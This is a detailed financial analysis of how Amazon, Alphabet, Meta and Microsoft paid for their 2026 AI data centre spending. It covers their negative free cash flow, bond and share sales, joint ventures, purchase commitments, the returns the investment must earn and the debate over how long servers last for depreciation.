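The run would cost $70–140 million at about $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, close to what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024. Even at prices 30% higher, the run would be less than 2% of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's entire capacity at the end of 2025 could complete 150–300 such runs in a year. Final training runs of this size therefore cannot explain why the company wants so much more capacity.

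Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the LessWrong thread that because Kaplan said "most," Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations without contradicting the statement. Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, so the statement does not show how far its largest run fell below the old trend.

### Why the companies still want more

Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards good results.

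The later stages of training can matter a lot. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better after pretraining than its o3 did, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability and GPT-4.5 scored 137. Much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning. That is partly an algorithmic advance, but it also requires computing power, and models trained to reason at length use more of it each time they answer a question.

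Discovering better algorithms also takes computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the resources required doubled each year. A company that relies on algorithmic progress may therefore run many more experiments even if its final training runs stay the same size.

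Demand from users is the more direct reason. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A developer trains a model once but must run it for every request, and an agent that works on a task for hours makes many requests. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which is hard to explain if the new data centres already provided more capacity than customers wanted.

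Larger runs may still come. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on safety, and Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Project Rainier, at its size at the end of 2025, would need about three months to do that many operations with 16-bit numbers.

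## Free cash flow

Free cash flow is the operating cash flow left after capital spending. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year ending September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. Amazon's was negative in each of the first three quarters of 2026. Alphabet's turned negative in the second quarter and Meta's in the third.

### Amazon's free cash flow in 2026

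Amazon had free cash flow of $11.2 billion in 2025, after net spending (purchases minus asset sales and incentives) of $128.3 billion. A rough forecast for 2026 is free cash flow of about minus $33 billion. This assumes that operating cash flow grows 20% again, to $167.4 billion, and that net spending is $200 billion, the plan Amazon announced in February.

Amazon (2026) reported in October that its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Operating cash flow was $168.3 billion, almost exactly the assumed amount, so net spending of $210.7 billion explains the whole difference. The periods do not match perfectly because the twelve months include the last quarter of 2025.

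Amazon usually quotes twelve-month totals because its cash flow is seasonal. In 2025, free cash flow was minus $7.2 billion in January to March and $16.0 billion in the holiday quarter, which was more than the total for the year. The twelve-month total was still positive in March 2026, at $1.2 billion (Amazon, 2026), and first fell below zero in June. Chittum (2026) counted two negative quarters in a row by October, which is correct if each quarter is measured by its twelve-month total.

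### The four companies by quarter

Several of these figures are calculated from yearly and nine-month totals. Microsoft's figure in the first column covers the year to September 2025 and equals Fitzgerald's total minus the other three companies' figures.

| Free cash flow ($ billion) | 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 11.2 | 16.0 | −17.2 | −7.7 | −33.5 |
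| Alphabet | about 73 | 24.5 | about 10 | −5.9 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 43.6 | 14.1 | – | 0.8 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | about 78 | 5.9 | – | 19.6 | – |

Microsoft was the only one of the four companies with positive free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The other three had a combined shortfall of about $47 billion, if Fitzgerald's total follows the companies' own definitions.

### What analysts' forecasts implied

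Before the companies announced their plans, analysts expected them to spend far less and therefore have far more cash left over. LSEG's average forecast of Amazon's 2026 spending was $144.7 billion. Spending that much would have left Amazon about $24 billion of the operating cash it produced in the year to September.

Forecasts of Alphabet's spending were also too low. If it had spent the forecast $115–119.5 billion, its free cash flow in the year to September would have been $60–65 billion, but it was $19.7 billion.

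Amazon's shortfall was easy to foresee when it published its plan, because the planned spending exceeded its operating cash flow. The plan still exceeded operating cash flow for the year to September, which had grown 29%.

### The third quarter of 2026

The four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell by $88 billion in one quarter, from $150.6 billion in June to $62.4 billion in September. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta accounted for about $81 billion of the fall, and Microsoft for about $7 billion.

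| July–September ($ billion) | Operating cash flow, 2025 and 2026 | Capital spending, 2025 and 2026 | Free cash flow, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 35.5, 42.4 | 34.2, 75.9 | 1.3, −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 48.4, 42.3 | 24.0, 51.4 | 24.5, −9.1 |
| Meta | 30.0, 32.8 | 19.4, 34.9 | 10.6, −2.1 |
| Total | 113.9, 117.5 | 77.6, 162.2 | 36.4, −44.7 |

The three companies' operating cash flow rose by only 3%, while their capital spending more than doubled.

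Amazon's $75.9 billion is its cash spending minus proceeds from property and equipment sales and incentives. It is close to Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion, so finance leases cannot explain much of Amazon's unusually high spending in the quarter. To meet its forecast of $220 billion for the year, Amazon would have to cut net spending to about $48 billion in the fourth quarter. If it does, and operating cash flow is 20% higher than in the fourth quarter of 2025, free cash flow would be about $18 billion for the quarter and minus $41 billion for the year. With the same operating cash flow but net spending at the third-quarter level, free cash flow for the year would be about minus $69 billion.

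### One-off items and the trend

Alphabet's operating cash flow fell 13% in the third quarter, although its operating income rose 30%. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) attributes most of the difference to working capital, the money a company ties up in day-to-day business, such as goods in stock and bills customers have yet to pay. Changes in working capital used $17.4 billion of cash, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier.

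Alphabet spent part of that money on chips. It has begun selling complete systems built around its TPUs, and it must pay for the parts before customers pay for the systems. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September, including a $3.2 billion increase in the third quarter. Alphabet also paid a fine to the European Commission. Fitzgerald quotes the company citing both the inventory growth and the fine as reasons for its negative free cash flow.

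The fine is a one-time cost, but the spending on inventory may recur. Alphabet will get that money back when it sells the systems, though it will need more inventory if the business keeps growing.

Without any change in working capital, Alphabet would have had operating cash flow of $59.7 billion and free cash flow of about $8 billion. The temporary items therefore explain why free cash flow was negative that quarter, but most of the fall from $24.5 billion a year earlier came from capital spending, which rose by $27.4 billion. To meet its capital spending forecast for the year, Alphabet must spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, more than the adjusted operating cash flow of $59.7 billion.

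Meta's largest unusual item, a charge of about $10 billion for a settlement with state attorneys general over young people's safety, reduced profit much more than cash. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade, an average of $1.8 billion a year. The charge helped cut operating income by 37%, to $13.0 billion (Meta, 2026), but operating cash flow still rose about 9%. Meta's free cash flow was negative because its capital spending rose 80%.

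Meta could face a larger legal payment. Hours before the results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, more than half of its 2025 free cash flow. Meta plans to appeal.

Amazon held Prime Day, its summer sale, in the second quarter in most large countries in 2026, after holding it entirely in the third quarter in 2025. That probably moved some cash from the third quarter to the second. Free cash flow for the two quarters combined, which the shift doesn't affect, still fell from $2.4 billion in 2025 to minus $41.2 billion in 2026.

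### Why profit can rise at the same time

Amazon's free cash flow fell by almost $35 billion in the third quarter, while its operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion and its operating margin reached a record high.

Buying a server reduces free cash flow by the full price immediately, but reduces profit gradually, as the server depreciates. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment and recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation. The $43.0 billion difference will reduce profit in later years.

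Net income, the profit after tax and investment gains, can differ even more from cash flow. Amazon (2026) attributes most of its second-quarter net income of $62.6 billion to $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, primarily on its investments in Anthropic. Amazon cannot pay for a data centre with those gains unless it sells its stake or borrows against it. A fall in the value of Alphabet's shareholdings reduced its third-quarter profit by $8.7 billion without using any cash.

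Free cash flow leaves out what a company spends on acquisitions and on stakes in other businesses. Amazon spent $39.8 billion on these in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.7 billion a year earlier. Together with its negative free cash flow of $24.9 billion, this left a shortfall of $64.7 billion, which Amazon covered with $67.0 billion of new long-term debt.

Free cash flow also excludes the cost of paying employees in shares. Alphabet's share-based pay was $8.6 billion in the third quarter, an expense that reduced its profit but not its operating cash flow. Meta spent $18.4 billion in 2025 on taxes connected with employees' shares, which it also records outside free cash flow.

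### Buybacks, reserves and jobs

When free cash flow shrinks, a company must spend less on something else, run down its savings or raise outside money. Share buybacks are the easiest to cut, because a company can stop them without breaking a contract or closing a business.

Alphabet spent an average of $11.4 billion a quarter on buybacks in 2025, but nothing in the third quarter of 2026. That saving was larger than the quarter's $9.1 billion shortfall. Alphabet also sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the quarter. Meta bought back $26.3 billion of shares in 2025, but none in the fourth quarter, before it announced its 2026 plan. It continued to pay dividends, which totaled $5.3 billion for the year.

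Amazon reported no buybacks or dividends in its cash flow statements for 2024, 2025 and the first half of 2026, so it had none to cut. Microsoft could still afford both and returned more than $43 billion to shareholders in the fiscal year to June 2026. In the last quarter of that year, it returned $10.2 billion, about half of its free cash flow.

Borrowing has replenished the companies' cash reserves. Amazon's cash rose from $90.1 billion at the start of 2026 to $104.7 billion in March, then fell to $80.9 billion in June. Meta had $81.6 billion of cash and securities at the end of 2025, after raising $29.9 billion from debt in the fourth quarter.

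Capital spending is less clearly connected to job cuts. Microsoft's workforce was 2% smaller in June 2026 than a year earlier, and the company had offered voluntary retirement and cut jobs at Xbox. Amazon set aside $730 million for severance at the end of 2025. Neither company described the cuts in its results as a way to pay for data centres, and Microsoft's operating expenses still grew 10% in the June quarter. Meta's workforce grew 6% in 2025.

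Job cuts also save little compared with capital spending. If a company cut 10,000 jobs that cost $300,000 a year each, it would save $3 billion a year, or 1.4% of Amazon's $220 billion plan. Meta intends to move money to AI from Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, according to Gerut. The division lost $19.2 billion in 2025, so even eliminating the entire loss would cover only about a seventh of Meta's capital spending for 2026.

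### Microsoft's forecast for fiscal 2027

In July 2026 Hood told analysts that Microsoft expects "to remain free cash flow positive in FY27", the fiscal year ending in June 2027. She gave no amount. The forecast covers the full year, so Microsoft could have a negative quarter and still meet it.

Hood's later comments on spending imply capital expenditure of at least about $195 billion in that fiscal year, or an average of $49 billion a quarter. Microsoft's operating cash flow was $55.4 billion in April to June 2026 but $35.8 billion in October to December 2025. If it grows 30% year over year, as it did in the June quarter, it would be about $47 billion in October to December 2026. Free cash flow for the fiscal year could therefore be positive but small. Some of the capital expenditure will be new finance leases, which reduce the cash Microsoft has to pay upfront.

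### When negative free cash flow is a warning

A growing business often spends more cash than it produces, because it pays for new capacity before that capacity earns anything. Amazon's free cash flow was negative in 2021 and 2022, while the company was doubling its warehouse network, and became positive again in 2023, when it cut capital spending.

In the year to June 2026, Amazon generated $161.4 billion of operating cash and recorded $75.2 billion of depreciation and similar costs. If it had stopped expanding and spent only that $75.2 billion, as a rough allowance for replacing worn-out assets, it would have had about $86 billion left. On that measure, the existing business funds itself, and free cash flow is negative because of spending on expansion. But the allowance will grow as the new servers age, and it is already too low if they wear out or become obsolete faster than the accounts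 assume.

Falling operating cash flow would be a more worrying sign than rising capital spending, since it would mean that the existing business was weakening. Amazon's operating cash flow grew 29% in the year to September. Alphabet's fell in the third quarter but was 13% higher over the first nine months. In Gerut (2026), *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, the analyst Luke Lango called Alphabet's difficulty a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a lack of demand. Lango also wrote that Alphabet was now paying for its AI expansion with shareholders' money instead of its own cash. That overstates the change, because operating cash flow still covered 82% of Alphabet's capital spending in the quarter. It covered 94% at Meta and 56% at Amazon.

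Hood argued in July that Microsoft could slow its spending if demand weakened. Processors are the largest part of that spending and have fairly short delivery times, so Microsoft could order fewer of them. It could also delay construction. "We can fund this plan," Jassy said in October in response to the same worry about Amazon.

A company can't cut its spending as easily once it has signed contracts for future deliveries. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, equal to about five years of its operating cash flow at the latest yearly rate. The payments are spread over several years, but Alphabet would still owe much of the money if demand for AI fell. Its free cash flow could therefore stay negative even after it stopped expanding.

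## Borrowing, leases and joint ventures

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have covered their cash shortfalls mainly by borrowing. At the end of 2025, Meta had $58.7 billion of long-term debt, twice as much as a year earlier, and Alphabet had $46.5 billion. Amazon owed about $65 billion and Microsoft about $40 billion.

Alphabet's long-term debt reached $98.2 billion in June 2026 (Alphabet, 2026). It sold another $28.7 billion of bonds in the third quarter, which would bring the total to about $127 billion. Amazon raised $67.0 billion of long-term debt in the first half of the year, so it probably owed about $130 billion by June.

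### The bond sales

Investors often judge the interest on a company's bond by its spread, which is how many percentage points more it pays than a US government bond (a Treasury) of similar length. The terms of Alphabet's bond sales from February to June 2026 come mainly from its filing, and those of its August sale come from *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (Dina, 2026).

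| Date | Company | Amount | Years to repayment | Interest | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Meta | $30 billion | 5–40 | 1.1 points over Treasuries on the longest bond | about $125 billion |
| November 2025 | Alphabet | $17.5 billion | 3–50 | 1.07 points on the longest | about $90 billion |
| November 2025 | Amazon | $15 billion | 3–40 | 0.85 points on the longest | about $80 billion |
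| February 2026 | Alphabet | $20 billion | 3–40 | 4.80% on average, 0.95 points on the longest | above $100 billion |
| February 2026 | Alphabet | £5.5 billion | 3–100 | 5.31% on average | – |
| February 2026 | Alphabet | 3.1 billion Swiss francs | 3–25 | 1.06% on average | – |
| April–June 2026 | Alphabet | €9.0 billion | average 13 | 3.90% on average | – |
| April–June 2026 | Alphabet | C$8.5 billion | average 15 | 4.35% on average | – |
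| April–June 2026 | Alphabet | ¥576.5 billion | average 8 | 2.65% on average | – |
| August 2026 | Alphabet | $25 billion | 2–40 | 1.3 points on the longest | about $115 billion |

Alphabet opened another euro bond sale on 2 November, in seven parts, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Alphabet taps European debt markets for a €6 billion bond sale* (2026) puts the size at €6 billion. Amazon also borrowed heavily in 2026. One of its bond sales drew more orders than Alphabet's did in August, according to Dina.

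Alphabet's franc and yen bonds carry low rates partly because interest rates are low in Switzerland and Japan. The debt is not necessarily cheap, because Alphabet must either accept the risk that those currencies rise against the dollar or pay to protect itself. Selling bonds in six currencies lets the company reach more lenders.

Alphabet's 40-year dollar bonds had a spread of 0.95 percentage points in February and 1.3 in August. An extra 0.35 points on the whole $25 billion would cost only about $88 million a year, but it shows that investors wanted more compensation for lending to Alphabet. The company's larger spending plan had helped cause a fall in technology bond prices in July, and a Meta data centre financing had drawn a lukewarm response. Alphabet told investors it now plans to sell bonds in the United States twice a year.

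The orders overstate demand because investors often ask for more of a popular bond than they want, expecting to receive only part of their order. Some also withdraw when the seller lowers the rate. But even a much smaller order book would have covered Alphabet's August sale. Hyperscalers issued about $194 billion of bonds in the first seven months of 2026, nearly 80% more than a year earlier.

### Alphabet's new shares

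In June 2026 Alphabet raised $49.5 billion by selling shares. A public offering of ordinary shares brought in $20.5 billion, and the investment company Berkshire Hathaway bought $10.0 billion more. The other $19.0 billion came from mandatory convertible preferred shares, which pay a 6.25% dividend, about $1.2 billion a year, and turn into ordinary shares in May 2029.

Each $1,000 of the preferred shares linked to Alphabet's Class A stock will convert into between 2.252 and 2.816 Class A shares, depending on the stock price at conversion. At $300, holders get 2.816 shares worth $845. At $400, they get 2.5 shares worth $1,000, and at $500, 2.252 shares worth $1,126. Holders bear the loss if the price falls below about $355, and Alphabet never has to repay the $1,000 in cash.

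Alphabet also arranged to sell up to $40 billion of ordinary shares gradually, mainly to pay taxes connected with employees' shares. It had sold none by the end of June. Dina's figure of nearly $85 billion for the June share sales is much higher than the amount in the filing, perhaps because it includes part of this programme.

Alphabet raised about $143 billion in the first nine months of the year. About $62 billion came from selling shares, including $12.4 billion in the third quarter, and $80.8 billion came from bonds. Its free cash flow over the same period was only about minus $5 billion, so most of the money did not cover a shortfall from capital spending. Alphabet spent $29.5 billion on the security company Wiz and $5.9 billion on the power developer Intersect, and it has promised up to $20 billion to an unnamed private company if that company meets certain targets by 2030. The money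 also gives Alphabet a reserve for 2027, when it expects to spend significantly more.

### How Meta's Louisiana venture works

Meta uses joint ventures to build some data centres largely with other investors' money. The biggest is Hyperion, a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta formed a venture to develop the campus. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns the other 20%.

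Meta transferred the land and its unfinished buildings to the venture. Because these were worth more than Meta's 20% share, it received cash for the difference. Meta recorded $2.55 billion from the venture in the last quarter of 2025.

A company on Blue Owl's side of the venture then borrowed about $27 billion by selling bonds that mature in 2049. The asset manager Pimco bought most of them. The bonds pay 6.58%, while the longest-term bonds Meta sold that month pay 5.75%. On $27 billion, the difference is about $220 million a year. Meta's rent will cover the interest, so Meta indirectly pays this extra cost even though it is not the borrower.

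The money is for the buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Meta manages the construction and will buy the servers itself. Rent on the Louisiana site begins in 2029. The first lease lasts four years, and Meta can extend it.

A four-year lease would normally be too short to support bonds that run until 2049, so Meta also gave a guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must pay the difference, up to a limit. For example, if the agreed amount were $20 billion and the campus were worth $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion, provided that is within the limit.

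Little of this appears in Meta's main accounts. Meta treats the contract as an operating lease, so the rent will not count as capital spending. It also leaves the venture's debt off its balance sheet because it says it does not control the decisions that most affect the venture's results. A sceptic could dispute that judgement, since Meta manages the construction, is the only tenant and bears part of the loss if the campus falls in value. The main accounts include Meta's stake and will later include the rent, while the notes describe the future lease payments and the guarantee.

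Meta has a similar venture in Texas, where rent begins in 2028. According to Fitzgerald, the two projects should cost $41 billion together, of which Meta will provide 20%, or $8.2 billion. Louisiana accounts for about $27 billion and Texas for about $14 billion. If Meta had built both itself, it would have needed another $32.8 billion over several years, equal to almost a quarter of its planned 2026 spending.

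### Purchase commitments and future leases

The companies' bonds total less than the payments they have promised under contracts. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares the totals in their filings for the end of September 2026.

| Future payments ($ billion) | Purchase commitments | Part due soon | Leases not yet begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 924 | 213 within 12 months | 131 |
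| Amazon | 254 | 78 by the end of 2027, for property and equipment only | 165 |
| Meta | 455 | 167 by the end of 2027 | 356 |

Microsoft's filing gives no total for its purchase commitments. The other three companies' totals are not directly comparable with one another. When a price or quantity can vary, Alphabet generally counts the most it might have to pay, while Amazon and Meta count the minimum. Amazon also leaves out ordinary orders that it can generally cancel.

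*Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026) reports that Alphabet's commitments were $811 billion at the end of June. By the end of September, they had risen to $924 billion. About $802 billion of the September total comes from contracts with more than a year left, mainly for the supply of chips and other equipment. The remaining $122 billion is mostly open purchase orders. Alphabet expects to make the great majority of the supply payments by 2031, but some of its energy contracts last until 2054.

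If the $711 billion due after the first 12 months were spread evenly over the following four years, Alphabet would owe about $178 billion a year. That is close to the $180 billion of operating cash it produced in the year to September. But much of the $711 billion is part of future capital spending, not in addition to it, and some is for the TPU systems that Alphabet sells.

The companies have limited ability to cancel their commitments. Meta describes its $455 billion in commitments as non-cancellable. Most of that is for servers, networking equipment, energy and computing capacity rented from other cloud companies. Meta must also pay up to $14.7 billion for further cloud capacity, but will owe less if the supplier sells that capacity to someone else. Alphabet's energy contracts generally require it to pay for a minimum amount of energy whether or not it uses it, and to pay a substantial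 fee if it ends the contracts early.

Amazon's $160 billion in property and equipment commitments fall due sooner. It owes $14 billion by the end of 2026, $64 billion in 2027, and less than $30 billion in any later year. Its other $95 billion in commitments is for energy, software, and films and other digital content.

The leases in the table total $651 billion, about as much as the four companies' combined spending plans for 2026 at the start of that year. Alphabet's leases, which totalled only $85 billion in June, are mostly for data centres. They will start between 2026 and 2031 and last up to 26 years. Meta's will start by 2036 and last up to 30 years.

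On its October results call, Alphabet reported $152 billion in leases that had not begun and other obligations. The leases account for $130.5 billion. The other $21.5 billion may be money promised to companies in which Alphabet invests, since those promises totaled $21.9 billion in June.

### Alphabet's guarantees for other companies

Alphabet also promises to pay the data centre rent of some other companies if they cannot. These promises, called backstops, covered $48.0 billion at the end of September, up from $16.9 billion in December (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). Alphabet has agreed to provide another $27.7 billion of backstops.

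A backstop helps a smaller cloud company whose credit is too weak to finance a building. The company signs a long lease and Alphabet guarantees the rent, so a lender is willing to finance the building because it can rely on Alphabet. If the company fails, Alphabet pays the rent and takes over the space.

*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts Alphabet's total guarantees for data centres and power equipment at $98.5 billion. That is the most Alphabet could have to pay, and it will owe nothing if the other companies meet their obligations. But tenants are most likely to fail when demand for AI computing is weak, which is also when Alphabet would have least use for their buildings.

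### The risk to lenders

At the end of 2025, the credit rating agency S&P rated Microsoft AAA, its highest grade. It rated Alphabet AA+, Amazon AA and Meta AA−, the next three grades. The bonds for Meta's Louisiana venture had an A+ rating, one step below Meta's own.

Investors can also insure against a company's default by buying a credit default swap. In late 2025, five years of cover on Oracle cost about 1.2% of the insured amount each year. Cover on the four hyperscalers, which had much less debt relative to their earnings, cost roughly half as much or less. These prices also reflect demand from investors hedging other AI holdings, so they do not directly measure the chance of default.

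Those who defend the borrowing usually argue that the companies' debt is low relative to their earnings. The table compares debt at the end of 2025 with operating income before depreciation for calendar 2025, or for the fiscal year to June 2025 in Microsoft's case.

| Company | Debt ($ billion) | Operating income before depreciation ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 46.5 | 150 | 0.3 |
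| Amazon | about 65 | 146 | 0.4 |
| Meta | 58.7 | 102 | 0.6 |
| Microsoft | about 40 | 163 | 0.2 |

Many companies with sound credit ratings owe two or three times their yearly earnings on this measure. Alphabet's ratio has roughly doubled since then but is still low. Its September debt of about $127 billion was 0.65 times its annualized third-quarter earnings. In the first half of 2026, it earned more interest on its savings ($2.8 billion) than it recorded as interest expense ($1.8 billion).

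Official bodies have worried more about the wider AI boom than about these four companies. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that an AI bust was less likely than some earlier busts to damage the financial system, because companies had not financed the boom with debt. Meta sold its $30 billion of bonds about two weeks later, and each large bond sale since has weakened his argument.

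In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. It expected about half of the money to come from outside the largest companies' own cash flow, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that if AI companies' values fell sharply, losses on those loans could spread through the financial system. The four hyperscalers could withstand such a fall better than the smaller cloud companies that borrow to build for them.

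The low debt ratios also leave out leases, which matter most at Meta. If Meta paid its $356 billion of future leases evenly over 20 years, it would pay about $18 billion a year, equivalent to about $220 billion of debt today at a 5% interest rate. Adding that to Meta's bonds would raise its ratio from 0.6 to about 2.8. This comparison is unfavourable to Meta because it includes leases that start as late as 2036 but uses earnings from 2025, before the new data centres have brought in any revenue.

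## What the investment has to earn

To earn a 10% return on the $650 billion they first planned to spend in 2026, the four companies need about $118 billion a year from the new assets, after running costs. That assumes their servers last six years. If the servers last only three, the companies need about $185 billion a year. Cloud revenue grew quickly enough in 2026 to make the lower figure look attainable, but a large part of Microsoft's growth came from one customer, OpenAI, which relies on investors for some of its money.

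### A worked example for $100 billion

Suppose a company spends $60 billion on servers that last six years and $40 billion on buildings that last 25. Depreciation is $10 billion a year on the servers and $1.6 billion on the buildings, or $11.6 billion in total. Earning that much after running costs would only recover the $100 billion it spent.

To earn a 10% return, an investment's income each year must cover 10% of the money not yet recovered and repay some of that money, much as a mortgage payment covers interest and principal. For an asset that costs C and lasts n years, the income needed each year to earn a return of r, if it is the same every year, is C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

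| $ billion a year | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation on servers | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Depreciation on buildings | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Total depreciation | 11.6 | 21.6 |
| Income needed from servers | 13.8 | 24.1 |
| Income needed from buildings | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Total income needed | 18.2 | 28.5 |

Depreciation on the $650 billion plan would be about $75 billion a year if the servers last six years and $140 billion if they last three. At $730 billion, the middle of the October forecasts, the income needed rises to $133 billion with six-year servers or $208 billion with three-year servers.

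Revenue has to be higher than this, because the companies also pay for electricity, staff and repairs. If those costs take a third of revenue, the $650 billion plan needs about $177 billion of extra revenue a year, or $278 billion if the servers last three years.

In the model, a server earns the same amount every year, although rental prices usually fall as chips age. If income from the servers fell by 20% a year, the $100 billion investment would have to earn $25.5 billion in its first year instead of $18.2 billion. The model also has income starting within a year of the spending, and each further year of delay raises the required income by 10%. Taxes would also raise it, while any resale value would lower it.

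Some of the $650 billion is for warehouses and other things that have little to do with AI, and some of the computing power goes to research that may never produce revenue of its own. Each year's spending also adds to the amount the companies must earn. Their spending from 2024 to 2026 totals about $1.4 trillion, which must earn roughly $250 billion a year under the six-year assumption.

### How long the companies say servers last

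All four companies once depreciated servers over three or four years. They lengthened the period in steps, which raised their reported profits.

| Company | Server life in its accounts | Latest changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | from 4 years in January 2023 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | from 4 years in July 2022 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | from 5 years in January 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 or 6 years | from 5 to 6 years in January 2024, then back to 5 for some equipment in January 2025 |

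Amazon attributed its last change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Meta made the opposite change in the same month and expected it to reduce 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The two companies buy similar equipment, so at least part of the difference is due to judgement.

Alphabet's depreciation rose 38% in 2025, to $21.1 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $8.4 billion, 59% above the quarterly average for 2025. If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026 and 65% of it goes to equipment with a six-year life, that equipment will eventually add almost $22 billion to annual depreciation, more than the total for 2025. Meta's depreciation was about $19 billion in 2025. Amazon's broader charge, which includes items such as film and television costs, reached $75.2 billion in the year to June 2026.

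At Microsoft, the effect shows in the gross margin of its cloud business, which fell from 67% in the December quarter to 65% in the June quarter. In July, Microsoft forecast that its cost of sales would grow 23–24% in the September quarter and its revenue only 16–17%. It planned to protect its profit by holding growth in other operating expenses to 7–8%. The result was better than that. Operating income rose 21% and revenue 19%, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, so rising depreciation had not yet reduced the company's overall profitability. (The longer building life that Microsoft adopted in July helped very little.)

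### The charge that six years is too long

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the largest cloud companies of understating depreciation. He argued that the Nvidia chips and servers they were buying had a product cycle of two to three years, so the companies should not have been lengthening the period over which they depreciated their equipment. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and that Meta would overstate its 2028 profit by about 21%. The short-seller Jim Chanos had raised a similar objection about smaller companies that rent out GPUs.

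Microsoft spent about $91 billion on short-lived assets in the fiscal year to June 2026. Depreciating them over three years rather than six would raise the annual expense from $15 billion to $30 billion, a difference equal to about 10% of Microsoft's operating income for that year.

Assuming a longer useful life for servers changes when depreciation appears in the accounts, but not total depreciation or cash flow. If a server still earns money in its fifth year, a three-year schedule would have understated early profits and overstated later ones. Burry's charge is therefore right only if the servers lose their earning power well before the sixth year.

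Some statements from industry executives support him. Nvidia's Jensen Huang joked in March 2025 that once its Blackwell chips shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100. In November 2025, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he did not want to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on a single generation.

Evidence from actual use mostly suggests that chips have longer useful lives. Google said in 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use. CoreWeave's chief executive said that its A100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2020, were fully booked, and that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, the company rented them out again at 95% of the original price. These companies all have an interest in long chip lives, and a chip in full use may still earn too little to justify its book value.

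Rental prices allow a more exact test of the six-year depreciation schedule. An H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network, has a book value of $20,000 after three years on that schedule. To recover that over the next three years at a 10% return, the owner needs about $8,000 a year, or $1.31 an hour if customers rent the chip 70% of the time. Electricity and the building add roughly 40 cents an hour. The six-year life is therefore reasonable for this chip if it rents for more than about $1.70 an hour plus the cost of staff and repairs.

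H100s rented for about $2 an hour in 2025, which narrowly passes the test. GPU rental prices then rose about 30% in early 2026, and in July Hood cited short-term rental prices as a sign of scarcity. On this evidence, six years was not too long for chips bought in 2023.

That may not hold for chips bought in 2026. H100 rents fell by roughly three quarters between 2023 and 2025 as supply improved, and they could fall as far again when the current shortage ends. Electricity for an H100 costs less than ten cents an hour at $60 per megawatt-hour, so its owner would probably keep renting it out even at a price far too low to recover the original cost. Where power is scarce, though, the owner may scrap it early and use the power for a chip that does more work per watt.

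### Cloud and AI revenue

Growth at Azure and Google Cloud accelerated throughout the period for which the companies have reported since announcing their plans.

| Quarter ending | Azure growth | Google Cloud growth | Gross margin of Microsoft's cloud business |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 39% | 48% | 67% |
| March 2026 | 40% | – | 66% |
| June 2026 | 43% | 82% | 65% |
| September 2026 | 48% | more than 100% | – |

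AWS was growing 24% at the start of this period. In October, according to Fitzgerald, Amazon told analysts that AWS could grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Two years of 40% growth would nearly double its sales. Amazon made this forecast while defending its spending, but it gives investors a clear standard for judging the company.

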